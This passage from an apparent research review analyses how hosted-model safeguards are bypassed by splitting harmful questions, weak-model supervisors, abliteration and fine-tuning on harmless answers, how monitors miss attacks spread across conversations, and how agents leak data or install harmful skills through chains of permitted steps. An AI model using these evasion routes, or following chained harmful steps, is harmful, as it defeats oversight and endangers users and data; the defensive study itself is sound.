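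GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best jailbreak in the study raised this to 18.7%. Splitting the questions raised it to 45.3%, or 50.6% after the researchers trained the small model to divide questions better, using only harmless examples.

The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates what GPT-5 contributed. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so GPT-5 scored far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 30% when it did every step itself, so GPT-5's help added around 20 percentage points. That is still substantial, particularly because the questions covered a subject that GPT-5's developer works hard to safeguard.

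The hosted models also refused many of the parts. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0%. Refusal training evidently carries over to some parts of a harmful question, but not to enough of them.

Splitting offered less advantage against more permissive models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered 64.7% correctly when asked directly, the best jailbreaks outperformed splitting. Splitting lowered accuracy on a different set of biology questions that hosted models answer freely. It therefore helps by avoiding refusals and has no general benefit for reasoning. The gains were also modest on a smaller set of 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because the hosted models refused fewer of them.

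The questions measure knowledge, and choosing the right option from a list is much easier than carrying out a biological procedure. The researchers also selected questions that weak models fail, so the average gain would probably be smaller on a random sample of dangerous questions.

### Does mixing matter less as open-weight models improve?

On a fixed set of tasks, combining models must eventually matter less as open-weight models improve. If an open-weight model succeeds on a share w of the tasks by itself, a partner can add at most 1 − w, so a local model that can do every task gains nothing from a hosted one.

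Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues observed this when they repeated the biology test with several stronger open-weight models that were near the frontier in 2025. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

| Open-weight model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 81% |

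Qwen3-235B gained nothing from GPT-5 and 12 points from Gemini. With only 50 questions, the uncertainty on each gain is about six points, so even the Gemini result is tentative. Llama 3.1 405B gained the most, but Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues attribute its low score when working alone to refusals. An abliterated copy, modified to suppress refusals, would probably score higher by itself and gain much less from a partner.

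Combining models can help an attacker in two ways that are easy to confuse. A weak model may lack the ability to do a task, which only a more capable model can supply. Or it may have the ability but refuse, in which case abliteration (removing the model's refusal behavior) would solve the problem more easily than a hosted model. Abliterated versions of strong open-weight models are now easy to download, so an attacker has little reason to involve a hosted model unless they need its greater ability.

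Jones and colleagues predicted the opposite trend, that the danger from combinations would grow as both kinds of model improved. In their data, total success did rise with better models, though not consistently, since Llama 2 13B did worse than the 7B version with every partner. But higher total success doesn't mean that mixing adds more. If a future open-weight model completes 90% of a set of attacks alone and 92% with a partner, the attacks are more dangerous than before, but combining the models adds little.

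A local model can also be too weak to benefit. In the hacking experiment, Mixtral gained about 11 points from Opus, while the less capable Mistral 7B gained at most 4, probably because the weaker model could not make good use of the solutions it received. Local models should therefore benefit most when they are capable enough to use expert help but still need it.

Mixing models is becoming irrelevant for attackers whose tasks today's open-weight models can already handle. It remains useful for harder tasks that only the newest hosted models can do, as long as hosted models stay ahead. Each new hosted release changes which tasks those are, so an open-weight model can catch up with last year's frontier and still be well short of this year's.

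### A weak model in charge of stronger agents

A more recent paper, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), gave the open-weight model a different role, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a supervisor much like the planner in the previous section. The supervisor received the full goal, a difficult problem from a hacking competition. It then gave narrow jobs to agents running on the hosted model GPT-5.2, describing each job as ordinary engineering.

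gpt-oss-120b solved none of the problems when working alone, but between 36.7% and 40.0% when acting as a supervisor. Unlike in the earlier work, no person had to plan the attack or carry results from one model to another. The result suggests that coordinating a task requires less ability than completing it.

The result is stronger evidence about avoiding detection than about avoiding refusals, because GPT-5.2 would also attempt the same kind of problem when asked outright. The researchers used such attempts as a comparison. To study whether a monitor would notice this work, they assumed a provider policy that forbade it. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, almost always caught attacks split up within a single conversation, but it caught only about 20% of those spread over separate ones. By the time it noticed an attack spread over separate conversations, the agents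 had often carried out most of the exploit.

Attackers have already split real operations across sessions that each appeared innocent. But competition problems suit a weak supervisor because they have a definite answer that a program can check. A real target gives less feedback, and a supervisor that misjudges what its agents have found could waste a lot of their work.

### Training a local model on harmless answers

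In the combinations described so far, the attacker needs the hosted model each time they attempt a task. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, studied a variant in which the attacker needs it only to produce training data. They collected the hosted model's answers to harmless questions in a field close to the harmful one, then fine-tuned an abliterated open-weight model on them. The fine-tuned model worked without further help from the hosted model, so banning the attacker from the hosted service after that point would not stop them from using it.

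Kaunismaa and colleagues chose chemical weapons as the harmful field, using eight tasks from earlier research on safeguards and four open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. They removed chemicals with possible weapons uses from the training material, so that any improvement had to come from harmless chemistry. Most of the answers in that material came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

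PGR = (m(F) − m(W)) / (m(S) − m(W))

Here m is the score on the harmful tasks, W is the original open-weight model, F is the same model after fine-tuning, and S is the strong hosted model without its refusals. If the original scored 1, the hosted model 3 and the fine-tuned model 1.8, fine-tuning would have recovered 40% of the gap.

Averaged over the eight tasks, training on the hosted model's answers recovered 38.8% of the gap for Llama 3.3 70B and 24.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model. Fine-tuning on chemistry textbooks, or on the open-weight model's own answers, gave little improvement and sometimes made the model worse. The models therefore learned something from the hosted model's answers that they did not learn from the same quantity of public textbook material, at least when the researchers used the textbooks in this simple way.

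Answers from a better hosted model helped more. With answers from Claude 4 Opus, the same Llama model closed 71.1% of its gap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on one task it did considerably better than Sonnet. This is worrying for anyone who judges an open-weight model only at release, because people can later do more with it even if its developer changes nothing.

But recovering part of a gap does not show that someone could make a weapon. Nobody tested the procedures in a laboratory, and in chemistry one wrong solvent or temperature can make a whole procedure fail. The main grader was another AI model, which compared each answer with reference answers. Human experts checked a sample from four of the tasks and agreed with the grader's preferences 88% of the time. However, when the researchers deliberately added mistakes to good answers, the grader lowered the score for only 50.9% of them. A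 fine-tuned model's answers could therefore contain many errors that the score does not reflect.

A model that fully caught up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the top of the scale, would still be well behind the published literature. On harmless chemical procedures, the same grading method gave expert-checked journal articles 4.6 points, Sonnet 2.6 and Llama 0.8. The experiment is good evidence that harmless answers can transfer some harmful ability, but much weaker evidence that anyone could cause a disaster with the result.

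Refusals still had some value. When Kaunismaa and colleagues trained Llama on answers about chemical weapons, it recovered 50.9% of the gap, compared with 33.7% when they trained it on a matching set of harmless chemistry answers. Blocking the harmful answers thus removed about a third of the benefit, but moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus more than made up for that loss.

### Monitoring whole sequences of requests

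The most direct defence against a split task is to examine its parts together. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues first measured how well a guard model could recognise the parts one at a time. They used AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60 on parts of split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

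They then kept a short list of each user's most suspicious requests and had a model judge the list as a whole. With a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the most recent, because an attacker who also sends many ordinary requests would otherwise push the revealing ones off the list.

Even so, the method produced far too many false alarms for automatic bans. When one in 100 of an attacker's requests was harmful and the monitor caught 90% of cases, only 13% of its flags were correct. When requests were checked one at a time, only 1.5% of flags were correct. A provider could use such flags to choose accounts for human review.

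Monitors do better when the whole task appears in one conversation. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, the best monitors reached an AUC of 0.95 on split tasks. But every monitor was poor at timing its first alarm to fall between the agent's first harmful commitment and its completion of the harmful goal. The usual measures give full credit even if the alarm comes too early, when the work may still be innocent, or too late, after the data has been stolen.

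An attacker can avoid this kind of monitor by opening a new conversation. *Magnet* (2026) therefore argues that providers should track what a user has gradually enabled a model to produce over many sessions, instead of looking for signs of bad intent in each session. This suits split tasks, where the intent may never appear in any request, but a legitimate security engineer can accumulate much the same abilities as an attacker.

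The monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built also looks for attacks split across separate accounts. It scores each new request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from other users. Once a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model checks whether the worst examples belong to one attack. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 100 to 1, the monitor caught 65.8% of the distributed attacks, compared with 55% for the best standard monitor. Both wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The new monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

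That is a real but modest improvement. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests. The advantage was bigger when harmless traffic was only ten times as common, so it may be smaller still for services where the ratio must be far above 100. At a false alarm rate of 1.47%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would interrupt 14,700 of them. Raising the share of attacks caught to 85% increased the rate to 4.3%, or 43,000 conversations.

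Brown, Bhargav and colleagues also had six people try to defeat the monitor for two months, and fixed the weaknesses this exposed. The exercise showed that the monitor caught many ordinary jailbreaks because attackers reuse their wording across accounts. Catching these jailbreaks might justify the system to a provider even if determined attackers learn to hide a split task.

Monitoring of this kind has drawbacks besides false alarms. The provider has to record what people ask and link those records over time, which conflicts with the privacy that many businesses pay for. It also needs to identify users reliably, but someone can rotate between accounts. Stronger identity or payment checks would make that harder but would also burden every honest customer. If the provider cannot tell an application's users apart, as with the insurer, one person's suspicious requests could go unnoticed among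 everyone else's, or the provider might block the whole business because of them.

An attacker who combines a local model with a hosted one usually gives the openly harmful step to the local model, so the hosted model's provider has to recognise the plan from its most innocent parts. If the attacker spreads those parts over several providers, each provider sees even less of the plan.

### Refusing some harmless-looking help

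A provider could instead refuse more of the harmless parts. How much harmless use this would block depends on how closely the harmless and harmful subjects are related. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that training on the nearest branch of chemistry recovered 33.7% of the gap, compared with 16.9% for biology and 11.2% for inorganic chemistry. They regard this as somewhat promising for defenders, because a provider would not have to restrict all of science.

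The researchers' test of a strict filter was less promising. They tried to collect answers from a demonstration system that Anthropic had built to resist jailbreaks about chemical weapons. It refused 99.92% of their harmless questions about making chemicals, so the original method failed. They then asked about everyday subjects that involve some chemistry and obtained 4,035 usable answers. After training on these, Llama recovered 49.0% of the gap, about the same as the 47.2% it recovered with answers from an unfiltered model.

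A chemistry student would have found that system nearly useless, yet it gave almost no protection against this attack. To close the remaining route, the provider would have had to refuse questions about subjects as ordinary as food production. The demonstration system was much stricter than a commercial service could realistically be, so the 99.92% figure shouldn't be taken as typical. The demonstration does show that a filter can restrict legitimate users nearly as much as a ban on the subject would, without providing the protection of a ban.

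Vetting customers is a less wasteful way to restrict help. Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that providers could reserve advanced scientific abilities for customers they have checked, so a university chemist would keep access but an anonymous user would not. This would mainly disadvantage people who have good reasons for asking but no institutional backing, such as independent researchers, students and small firms in countries where the provider does few checks. Vetting, like filtering a model's training text, suits a narrow specialism such as dangerous chemistry much better than programming.

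Developers of open-weight models could also extend their worst-case tests to cover what a model could do with a hosted partner or after training on a hosted model's answers. Testing with the most capable hosted models in each dangerous subject would cover the most serious cases without trying every combination. But Jones and colleagues point out that each new model creates new combinations, so the tests have to continue after release. At that point, only the hosted provider can still tighten its safeguards.

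## Can an agent do harm when every step passes its check?

An agent can break a rule by combining steps that are each approved. It can leak data or run hostile code while carrying out an ordinary request from an honest user, whereas the split tasks in the previous section all began with someone who wanted a harmful result.

Suppose the insurer's claims agent may read claim files, summarise documents and send email. A clerk asks it to update a garage on a car accident claim. The agent opens the file, which includes the driver's medical report, writes a short summary and emails it to the garage. Clerks do all three things every day, and each would pass its own check, but the garage now knows about the driver's injuries.

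A check on a single tool call compares that call with a list of permitted actions. It doesn't cover the two facts that make the email a leak: the summary draws on a medical report, and the garage has no right to see one. By the time the agent sends the email, the summary is a paragraph of text with no record of its origin. Tightening the permissions on one tool doesn't help much, because a claims agent that can't read files or send email is of little use.

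*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "permission laundering" because the data loses its restrictions by passing through a series of permitted calls. Incoming data can cause the same problem. An agent asked to fix a software bug might search the web for a patch, download it, save it and run it. Each step makes sense, but the agent ends up running a stranger's code.

### When no model has the whole plan

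Dividing the work among several models makes such a leak harder to detect, because the information needed to spot it can be split so that no single model has enough. Suppose a hosted model plans the insurer's work, one local model reads and summarises files, another sends messages, and a guard model checks each message. The planner has the goal but never receives the medical report, because the insurer keeps medical details away from the hosted provider. The summariser has the report but isn't told who will get the summary. The sender has the summary and the address but not the file. The guard model receives a polite paragraph about a claim, which breaks no content policy.

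A check can also do harm if later models treat its result as permission. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* using skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load for a particular job. Agents running on five models installed a harmful skill in 1.1% of trials on average, but in 83.9% after another skill had produced a favourable security review. In a separate test with ten models, agents approved 15.7% of risky requests when the surrounding material was unrelated, and 34.0% when an earlier skill had given supportive advice that stopped short of approval. In the insurer's case, a model could pay a claim because an earlier model had noted that "the documents appear complete".

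The installation test used reviews that were deliberately wrong, so its results show how much weight agents give to a review but don't measure how often real reviews are wrong.

The number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of tools. Xie and colleagues define the risk of one path through an agent's skills as

r = a × q

where a is the probability that the agent takes the path and q is the probability of harm if it does. If N paths have an average risk of r̄, the chance that at least one causes harm is roughly

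R = 1 − (1 − r̄)ᴺ

An agent with 32 tools has 496 possible pairs and 4,960 possible sets of three. Someone who reviews the tools one at a time examines none of these combinations. If each combination had a risk of one in 10,000, R would be about 5% for the pairs and 39% for the sets of three. Xie and colleagues offer the formula as a way to account for risk and do not claim that real failures are independent. Most combinations are also irrelevant to any given job.

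### How common are these failures?

In July 2026, four Microsoft researchers made the fullest case for treating this as a practical problem. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that checks on separate tools miss dangerous combinations. Step-by-step checks failed, for example, in tests by Li and colleagues, where attacks made of harmless-looking steps succeeded more than 90% of the time.

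Schneider and colleagues also cite *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, March 2026), which tested 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools between them. It found 365 vulnerabilities across 19 of the applications and confirmed each one by getting the agent to carry out the unsafe action. Of these, 302 needed several tools, so a developer who tested tools separately would have missed about 83% of the total. Schneider and colleagues report the numbers correctly, but *ChainCaps* describes all 365 as multi-tool vulnerabilities.

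The 83% is probably a poor estimate of the share in agents generally, because Wu and colleagues built their system to find chains of tools that end in a dangerous action. They identified only 199 tools capable of such an action, which means many of the 365 vulnerabilities must end at the same tools. Developers could therefore close several vulnerabilities at once by limiting what one of those tools accepts, for example by letting it contact only approved websites.

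A malicious user triggered 225 of the vulnerabilities, and outside material, such as a web page, triggered the other 140. The vulnerabilities triggered by users matter most when the agent runs on someone else's computer, because a person running an agent on their own machine gains little by tricking it into running a command they could run themselves. Those triggered by outside material threaten both local and hosted agents, including the insurer's. GLM-5.2's resistance to public hijacking attacks, described earlier, would help only partly, since an agent can pass on harmful material without obeying any instruction hidden in it.

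Refusals gave some protection. On a sample of 100 confirmed vulnerabilities, the first version of a malicious input worked in 18.2% of attempts, partly because the models refused. After Wu and colleagues varied the inputs, 88.6% of attempts worked.

Susceptibility also varied greatly with the model driving the agent. When Xie and colleagues supplied two skills that were harmless alone but could do damage together, DeepSeek-V4 caused the damage in 91.5% of trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. But Opus 4.5 installed a harmful skill every time after a favourable review, so a model that resists one kind of combination may be very vulnerable to another.

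Across nine models, agents with both skills caused harm in 33.6% of trials, while agents with only one almost never did. Agents with one skill could rarely meet the definition of harm, because a trial counted as harmful only if one skill found a target and the other acted on it. The 33.6% rate is more informative than the comparison, because the instructions in those trials described an ordinary task and did not tell the agent to combine the skills harmfully. Explicitly telling agents to do so raised the rate only to 35.9%.

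*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined how often skills that pass a safety check individually are risky in pairs. Of 1,520 skills downloaded from a public registry called ClawHub, 651 passed the check, which gives 211,575 possible pairs. An automated scanner flagged 22% of these pairs because they combined abilities that are dangerous together, such as reading files and sending data out. A human auditor checked a sample of 200 flags, and the results imply that only about 18% of all the flags marked a real risk. The paper estimates that about 4% of all the pairs are risky. This estimate depends on one auditor, who had already seen two AI models' verdicts.

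Their work also includes evidence that combining skills doesn't explain every harmful action. They directly asked six models to download and run an unknown program, and varied which skills were installed. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, and in 11 of 18 with a risky pair. When a user openly asks for something harmful, the model's willingness matters more than which skills it has. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, tested cases where nobody asks for harm and the agent combines the skills while doing its job.

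### Permissions that can only shrink

ChainCaps, which Jiang and colleagues described in May 2026, attaches permissions to data as well as to tools. It is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and handles every call. For each piece of data, the proxy keeps a budget, the set of places the data may still go. Each entry names an action and its limits, such as saving to one folder or sending to one web address.

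In the garage example, it would work as follows:

1. The insurer writes a manifest for each tool, a file stating what the tool can do and what budget its data should start with. Medical reports may go to a clerk's screen or the claims folder. Published repair prices may go to either of those places or into an outside email.
2. The agent opens the medical report and the price list, and the proxy gives each its starting budget.
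3. The agent combines them in a summary. The proxy gives the summary only the permissions that both sources share, so it may go to the screen or the folder.
4. The agent tries to email the summary to the garage. Outside email is not in the summary's budget, so the proxy blocks the call. The agent can still show the summary to the clerk.

Written as a formula, the budget B of a tool's output y is

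B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Here x₁ to xₖ are the inputs, Pass(t) is the widest budget that tool t may give its output, and ∩ keeps only the permissions found in every set. No step in the formula can add a permission, so even if the report is reworded or translated, the proxy allows an email only if every source that contributed to it allowed that email from the start.

The proxy cannot detect which parts of a model's earlier reading influenced a new sentence, so Jiang and colleagues cautiously apply the budget of everything the agent has read to whatever it writes next. After opening one medical report, the agent couldn't send an outside email, even about an unrelated claim. Starting afresh for each task cut wrongful blocks from 45% to 20% on a set of difficult but legitimate tasks.

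Sometimes the insurer will want to send restricted data, for example to a hospital. Someone with authority can then issue a signed exception that works only once, and only for that request and data.

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 82 tasks, 56 of them attacks and 26 ordinary work. Five models each attempted every task three times with the proxy and three times without it.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without ChainCaps | Attacks that succeeded with ChainCaps | Ordinary tasks completed with ChainCaps |
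|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

Attacks succeeded 25% to 68% of the time without the proxy and 0% to 4.8% of the time with it. The agents still completed 96% to 100% of the ordinary tasks, so the worst result was about three failures in a model's 78 ordinary runs. This is a large improvement for a small loss of usefulness, although Jiang and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves and chose them to stress this kind of failure. The proxy also blocked all 46 attacks they adapted from other researchers' tests.

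Most of the remaining failures happened where the proxy could not monitor the data. An agent with command-line access may write a program that handles the data later, and the proxy has no record of what that program does. Jiang and colleagues say that closing this gap would need controls in the operating system or on the network.

For an ordinary business, the quality of the manifests is a bigger worry. In a separate test, ChainCaps blocked every attack when experts wrote the manifests and 90.9% when people wrote them using a checklist. With naive manifests, it blocked only 27.3% and let the agent finish just half of its ordinary tasks. These percentages could come from a test with as few as 11 attacks, so the exact values are imprecise, but the drop is too large to ignore. The main results therefore show what ChainCaps can do when set up by someone who understands every tool.

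Even perfect manifests would not prevent every kind of harm, because ChainCaps controls where data goes but cannot check whether the data is true. Suppose a fraudster sends the insurer a convincing letter and the claims agent pays. A manifest could prohibit letters from outside from influencing payments, but then the agent could not pay any claims.

### Policies for a whole set of tools

Schneider and colleagues' system first checks an agent's tools when a session starts, before the agent has read anything. Each tool has a policy stating how sensitive its data is (public, internal, confidential or restricted), whether it sends data outside, and where it may run. The system combines the policies of all the requested tools, keeping the strictest value for each setting, and refuses the session if the result contains a conflict. It would refuse the claims agent's session because a tool that reads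 confidential files may not share a session with one that sends email.

A second stage runs during the session. If the agent reads something more sensitive than expected from its tools' policies, the session's sensitivity level rises permanently, and any attempt to send anything outside then ends the session. ChainCaps is similar, but it keeps a separate budget for each piece of data instead of one level for the whole session.

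Sensitivity levels are simpler to manage than budgets but much less precise. With ten possible destinations, there are 2¹⁰ (1,024) possible sets of permitted destinations, and four levels cannot represent them all. For example, the insurer could not use levels to specify that a medical report may go to the hospital but not to the garage. It could do so with a budget, which records a yes or no for each destination.

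Schneider and colleagues tested their method on 32 tools governed by 16 policies. The default mode requires every tool to have clearance for the most sensitive data in the session, and it blocked 79.2% of policy pairs and 95.5% of sets of three. A looser mode lets tools with less clearance handle sensitive data as long as none of it leaves the organisation, and it blocked 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of sets of three.

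These are shares of all possible combinations, most of which no one would want to use, and they depend on the tools chosen for the trial. They can't be compared with ChainCaps' attack figures. Schneider and colleagues did not measure how many attacks their system would stop or how much ordinary work it would still allow. The email policy shows how restrictive the system could be. Neither mode allowed it alongside any of the other 15 policies, so an agent with permission to send email could have done almost nothing else.

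Schneider and colleagues defend this strictness because an organisation can notice and fix a wrongful block but cannot undo a leak. That argument is good for medical records but weaker when blocks are so frequent that staff look for ways around them. The researchers themselves expect tool developers to prefer permissive policies.

They also suggest splitting long jobs into shorter sessions with fewer tools. This could bring back the original problem, because if one session writes the summary and another emails it, the summary's confidential status must carry over to the second. The operator can specify how sensitive the starting data is, but the system treats it as public by default.

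Two simpler controls also examine combinations. Wang and colleagues propose a check that runs when a user installs a skill and warns if it would complete a dangerous set of abilities. The check takes less than a millisecond, but if only about 18% of its warnings are correct, users may soon ignore them. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (2026) reports a pilot in which checking the whole plan before any agent began work caught all ten harmful plans that checks on separate subtasks had missed. This requires a complete plan, which many agents never have because they choose each step only after seeing the result of the last.

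### Which controls work with an unguarded local model

A control placed between the model and its tools does not depend on the model's cooperation. If the insurer's local model had lost its refusals, ChainCaps would still block the email to the garage, because the proxy works from the data's budget. Jiang and colleagues did not test an abliterated model, but adding the proxy shrank the gap between the most and least susceptible models from about 43 percentage points to 5, which suggests that the choice of model matters much less with the proxy in place. A model without refusals might try harder to find a way around the proxy, so the insurer should also deny it the command line or confine it to a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the machine.

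| Control | Does it work with an unguarded local model? | Who can switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | No | Anyone who has the weights |
| Guard model on each message | Yes, but it can miss combinations | Whoever runs the application |
| Permission list for each tool | Yes, but it misses combinations | Whoever runs the tools |
| Check of the whole plan | Yes, if there is a plan to check | Whoever runs the application |
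| Policy for a set of tools (Schneider and colleagues) | Yes | Whoever runs the policy system; each policy's owner can loosen it |
| Budgets on data (Jiang and colleagues) | Yes, for data that passes through the proxy | Whoever runs the proxy; the holder of the signing key can grant single exceptions |

Whoever runs the application or its tools controls all the safeguards that work with an unguarded model. Like the optional local filters in the first section, these safeguards can protect the insurer from its own agent's mistakes and from hostile letters, but they cannot stop someone who runs an agent at home to commit fraud.

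The people who maintain the controls can also weaken them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, count insiders and operators as potential attackers because they can change policies and deployment settings. The survey recommends dividing duties between people, requiring approval for changes and keeping audit logs. Schneider and colleagues propose a similar division, in which tool developers write the policies and a central security team sets the minimum standards. At the insurer, the developer who wants the claims agent to run smoothly should not also hold the key used to sign exceptions.

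The agent must not be able to remove the controls either. If it runs under the same account as the proxy, it may be able to edit a manifest or call a tool directly. Running the proxy on a separate machine and storing the tools' passwords only there would prevent both. For the same reason, some limits hold even against a person who has complete control of their own computer. For example, a bank can cap payments or require a second approval on its own servers, whatever model sends the request.

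## Does running models locally make unsupervised action easier?

The controls in the previous section work only if somebody chooses to run them. If nobody does, an agent can act unsupervised, meaning that it pursues a task with no human approving its steps, no outside party monitoring it and nobody able to stop it.

When a model runs locally, no outside party monitors it or can shut it off. The operator can still require approval for each step and turn the machine off. Running locally therefore makes unsupervised action much easier for someone who wants it. An operator who wants to stay in control, such as the insurer, has to do the provider's share of the supervision too.

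### What an agent needs to act alone

An agent needs more than a model, and different parties control the different parts.

| What the agent needs | If the model is hosted | If the model runs on the operator's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| A capable model | The provider can close the account | The operator keeps the weights |
| The program that runs the agent's loop | Often runs on the user's machine, but does nothing without a model | The operator keeps it |
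| Tools | The provider can switch off the ones it supplies, such as its own web search | The operator keeps local tools, though outside services can refuse requests |
| Credentials, such as passwords and payment accounts | Whoever issued them can cancel them | Whoever issued them can cancel them |
| Computing power | The provider can withhold it | The operator keeps it, unless the machines are rented |

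A hosted provider can halt an agent mid-job just by cutting off its access to the model, unless the operator has set up a fallback to another model. The developer of a locally run model cannot do this. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged this before publishing GLM-5.3's weights.

Credentials are the exception. Like the bank's payment limits in the previous section, they stay under an outside company's control wherever the model runs.

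### How well open-weight models handle long tasks

An unsupervised agent would soon get stuck without a capable model. The best measurements of how long open-weight models can keep going come from cyber tests. AISI ran two kinds for its July 2026 study. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier. The longer test used a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

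AISI gave each model ten runs at the network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 also kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it was released.

This is where AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap comes from. In 2025 it measured a gap of six to ten months. The seven-month figure comes from the long test, so open-weight models seem to be further behind at the sustained work that unsupervised action requires. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the four-month result, because it has few simulated networks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

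UK AISI and CAISI (2026) then jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the same network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. The most capable American systems, which the evaluators ran with system-level safeguards off, averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable hosted models did so in six and seven of ten attempts. Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

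One success in ten is a rough measurement, compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. It is also less far from the leaders than it looks. If a job has n steps, and the agent gets through each with the same independent probability s, it finishes with probability

P = sⁿ

An agent that succeeds at 93% of steps finishes a 32-step job about one time in ten, while an agent that succeeds at 99% finishes about seven times in ten. Real steps vary in difficulty, as GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 suggests, but the calculation shows why a modest gain in reliability can turn a model that rarely finishes a long job into one that usually does.

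The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones. It had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path that its builders had put in for the attacker to find. The evaluators gave the model its initial access. They conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself when someone directs it to and gets it inside. The lack of a penalty for alarms matters a lot for an agent that fails nine times in ten. In the simulation, an operator could leave the agent running, and ten independent tries at a 10% chance each would give a 65% chance of at least one success. On a real network, an early failure might alert the defenders and spoil the later tries.

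### How large is the gap now?

GLM-5.3 has since overtaken both models. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model so far (quoted by Fasano and colleagues). The research organisation Epoch AI measured a wider gap than CAISI's four months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 where the hosted frontier stood six to seven months before. Such estimates depend on which tests are scored and which hosted models count as the frontier, so a disagreement of two or three months is not surprising. A defender would be reckless to plan around the longer figure.

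Neither estimate mainly covers long jobs, which the security company Irregular tested directly by giving GLM-5.3 thirteen attack scenarios in which each stage depended on the last. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. It worked across several machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment. The two sets of scenarios were not identical, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain.

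A gap in months is hard to picture, but it can be turned into a gap in the length of job. If hosted models can handle tasks of length H, that length doubles every d months, and open-weight models are g months behind, they can handle tasks of length

h = H × 2^(−g/d)

Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measured all three quantities for hacking in spring 2026. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the best hosted models succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours, that this task length was doubling every 5.7 months, and that open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind. Open-weight models could therefore manage tasks about half as long, or an hour and a half.

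In the same study, when Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of task it could manage more than tripled, from 3.1 hours to 10.5. This may matter more than the gap, because the gain took only more time and money. An open-weight model may not gain as much, but a local operator with idle hardware has little reason to cut a run short.

For general work, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated in September that open-weight models trailed hosted ones by 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla estimated that hosted models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours and that this length doubled every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag puts open-weight models at about 4.6 to 6.9 hours. It calculated a doubling time of 3.9 months for open-weight models, which would catch up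 in about eleven months if both trends held. That extrapolation is fragile, and Mozilla campaigns for open models. AISI also warned in July that past progress did not show whether open-weight models would match the sudden jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 has since come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits in Anthropic's tests, so that uncertainty is less reassuring than it was.

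### Does the agent keep to its instructions?

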